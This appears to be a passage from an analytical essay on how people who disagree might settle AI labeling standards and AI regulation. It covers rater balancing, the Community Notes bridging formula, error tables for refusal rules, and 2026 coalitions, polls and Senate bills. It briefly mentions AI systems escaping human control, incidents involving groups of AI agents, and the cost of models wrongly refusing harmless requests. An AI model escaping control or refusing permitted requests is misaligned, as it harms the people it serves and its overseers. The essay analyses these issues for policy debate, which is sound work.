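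Another approach is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each political camp. Work by Sap and colleagues gives a good reason to try it, because a pool drawn mostly from one camp will produce different labels from a mixed one. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it held feedback sessions with users and organizations across the political spectrum, but this gives participants much less influence than setting the labels would.

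The main objection is that balancing raters politically does not make their labels correct. Adding conservative raters to a liberal pool would probably lead it to mark fewer anti-Black posts and more harmless posts in African American English as toxic. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may also include few of the people a post insults, and it represents nobody outside the United States.

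X's Community Notes program replaces a simple average with a ranking that rewards agreement between camps. Its basic formula predicts each rating of a proposed note by adding four terms:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The program estimates these quantities from past ratings, without asking raters their party, and displays a note if its helpfulness is high enough. In a simplified example that leaves out the baseline and generosity, 80 raters have a leaning of +1 and 20 have a leaning of −1. All 80 in the first group like one note, and all 20 in the second reject it. The note's predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.5 × leaning, so its helpfulness is 0.5. Seventy percent of each group like a second note, which has a helpfulness of 0.7. The second note ranks higher, although 70 of the 100 raters like it and 80 like the first.

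A developer could use the same method to reward replies that raters in both camps like. The program's designers reported in 2022 that people who saw its notes were less likely to share misleading posts. But most proposed notes never get enough support to appear, and an AI model still has to answer when raters disagree.

Requiring both camps to agree also favors one of the two errors, and which one depends on what they have to agree about. In this example, 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. Raters in each camp flag 80 percent of the harmful replies and 10 percent of the others, and the two camps make mistakes independently.

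| A reply counts as harmful if | Harmful replies marked harmful | Harmless replies marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen camp flags it | 80 | 90 |
| Both camps flag it | 64 | 9 |
| Either camp flags it | 96 | 171 |

The effects would be smaller if the camps tended to make the same mistakes. Still, a system that marks a reply as harmful only when everyone agrees should worry people who mainly fear missed cases, and one that requires the same agreement to approve a reply should worry people who fear false labels.

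The critics could skip the argument about principles by reaching what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 1995 called incompletely theorized agreements. People who disagree about why a decision is right can often still agree on the decision. The federal commission that wrote sentencing guidelines after the 1984 reform worked this way. Its members could not settle whether punishment should mainly give offenders what they deserve or prevent crime, so they started from the average of past sentences. For a chatbot, the critics could agree on a set of reference answers. OpenAI wrote such answers for its bias test, though its grader did not give even these a perfect score.

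Such agreements may not extend to new cases. Two people may agree that a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, one because the information is dangerous and the other because making the weapon is illegal. They will then disagree about a request that is dangerous but legal. A language model constantly receives requests that nobody has labeled, so it needs more than a list of agreed answers. The sentencing commission's method also carried past practice into the new rules, which is a poor solution when the complaint is that past practice was unfair.

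Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than try to discover the one true morality. One of his proposals borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. For example, a Christian and an atheist may both support human rights.

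OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration all endorse truthfulness and political neutrality, which is evidence of consensus on general principles. But raters can rarely determine how to label a particular reply from a principle broad enough for everyone to accept. Agreed examples could partly make up for this by showing what the principles mean, and the principles could guide the model in cases the examples don't cover. Critics could still disagree about whether a new request resembled the agreed examples.

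People who reject the same proxy may want different replacements, so none of these approaches can rely on them to agree. A looser rule, added to the earlier refusal example, misses 200 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 95 harmless ones. One critic considers a miss no worse than a wrong refusal, and another considers it 20 times as bad. The last two columns show the total damage under each critic's weighting.

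| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Wrong refusals | Cost to a critic who counts a miss as 1 | Cost to a critic who counts a miss as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 200 | 95 | 295 | 4,095 |
| Current | 100 | 285 | 385 | 2,285 |
| Stricter | 50 | 570 | 620 | 1,570 |

Both critics can honestly sign a petition against the current rule, but it is the second choice of both, and each would replace it with the rule the other likes least. The campaigns against parole boards and money bail had a similar problem, because their supporters had not agreed on how many people to lock up.

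### Safety researchers and accelerationists

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while it warns that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

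The signers include the leaders of three groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. They also include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

People can agree that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving while disagreeing about whether the company wants too much regulation or too little. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, explains that Verdon fears the company will use its influence to lock competitors into safety requirements. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills.

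Dellinger considers the statement so vague that almost anyone could sign it. Its remedy is that vague, since it only urges people to "reject" the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". The signers do, however, share a fear that one company will become too powerful. The statement proposes no measure against concentrated power, such as antitrust enforcement, but the signers might agree on one even if they disagree about how fast AI should develop.

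The list of signatories is also an imperfect measure of who agrees. Nathan Lambert, who promotes AI models that anyone can download, called Anthropic "power seeking" but did not sign because he found the wording too strong. Hendrycks said that several safety groups agreed in private but feared losing funding or harming their relations with the company.

Another coalition had proposed specific remedies two months earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders, 20 organizations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers included the progressive consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but no prominent accelerationist. The letter shows that groups with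 different politics can agree on a remedy for AI risk, though this coalition was narrower than the one against Anthropic.

### What voters and legislators agree on

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

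The agreement weakens when these goals compete with others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more importance to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A Republican and a Democrat who both want human control may therefore disagree about a rule that slows American companies down. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could rate both safety and innovation as very important without having to choose between them. About four in ten trusted neither party to handle AI well.

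*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
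| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | Government approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The sponsors agree much more on a remedy than the signers of the November statement do. But most of them are Democrats, and the history of the FRONTIER Act suggests why broader agreement is difficult. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and others in July, set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft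 proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Trahan's revised bill does not override stronger state laws. That change may be why Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argued that Anthropic's own proposal, which the company had circulated in draft, was weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

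All three bills would also recreate the proxy label problem. A regulator cannot directly observe whether a model would cause a disaster, so it must rely on evaluations, which can miss a dangerous ability or make a harmless model look dangerous. Legislators who agree to block "dangerous" models can still disagree about which test results should count, just as supporters of risk tools disagreed about which arrests should count.

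### When the harm would fall on everyone

Some of these disputes differ from the one over parole in whom an error would hurt. In parole, a missed crime hurts its victim and a false arrest hurts the person arrested, so people can sympathize with one more than the other. If a warning were missed and an AI system escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, it would hurt people of every party, including those who had opposed restrictions. Critics on both sides therefore have a reason to fear the same error, which may help explain why both parties' voters want human control.

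Caution would still burden some people more than others. A company that has to delay a model loses revenue, and a patient may wait longer for a treatment that the model could have helped find. People who expect to be harmed by a delay have a reason to demand stronger evidence of danger.

Evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe is harder to collect than evidence about parole violations. Illinois could count violations among thousands of men, but there is no similar record of past AI catastrophes. Suppose two critics agree that a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as delaying a model. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. If one critic thinks it lowers the chance by one in 100 and the other thinks one in a million, they will reach opposite decisions despite having the same values. More evidence could in principle lead them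 to agree, but they cannot wait for outcomes as Ohlin did when he revised his tables each year.

Smaller incidents can supply part of what is missing. The 20 organizations' letter to the Senate cited that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents, and the original FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report serious incidents. But the number of incidents a company reports depends on how closely it monitors its own systems, much as Van Vechten's violation rates depended on enforcement. A regulator who ranked AI companies by reported incidents could penalize the company that monitored its systems most closely.
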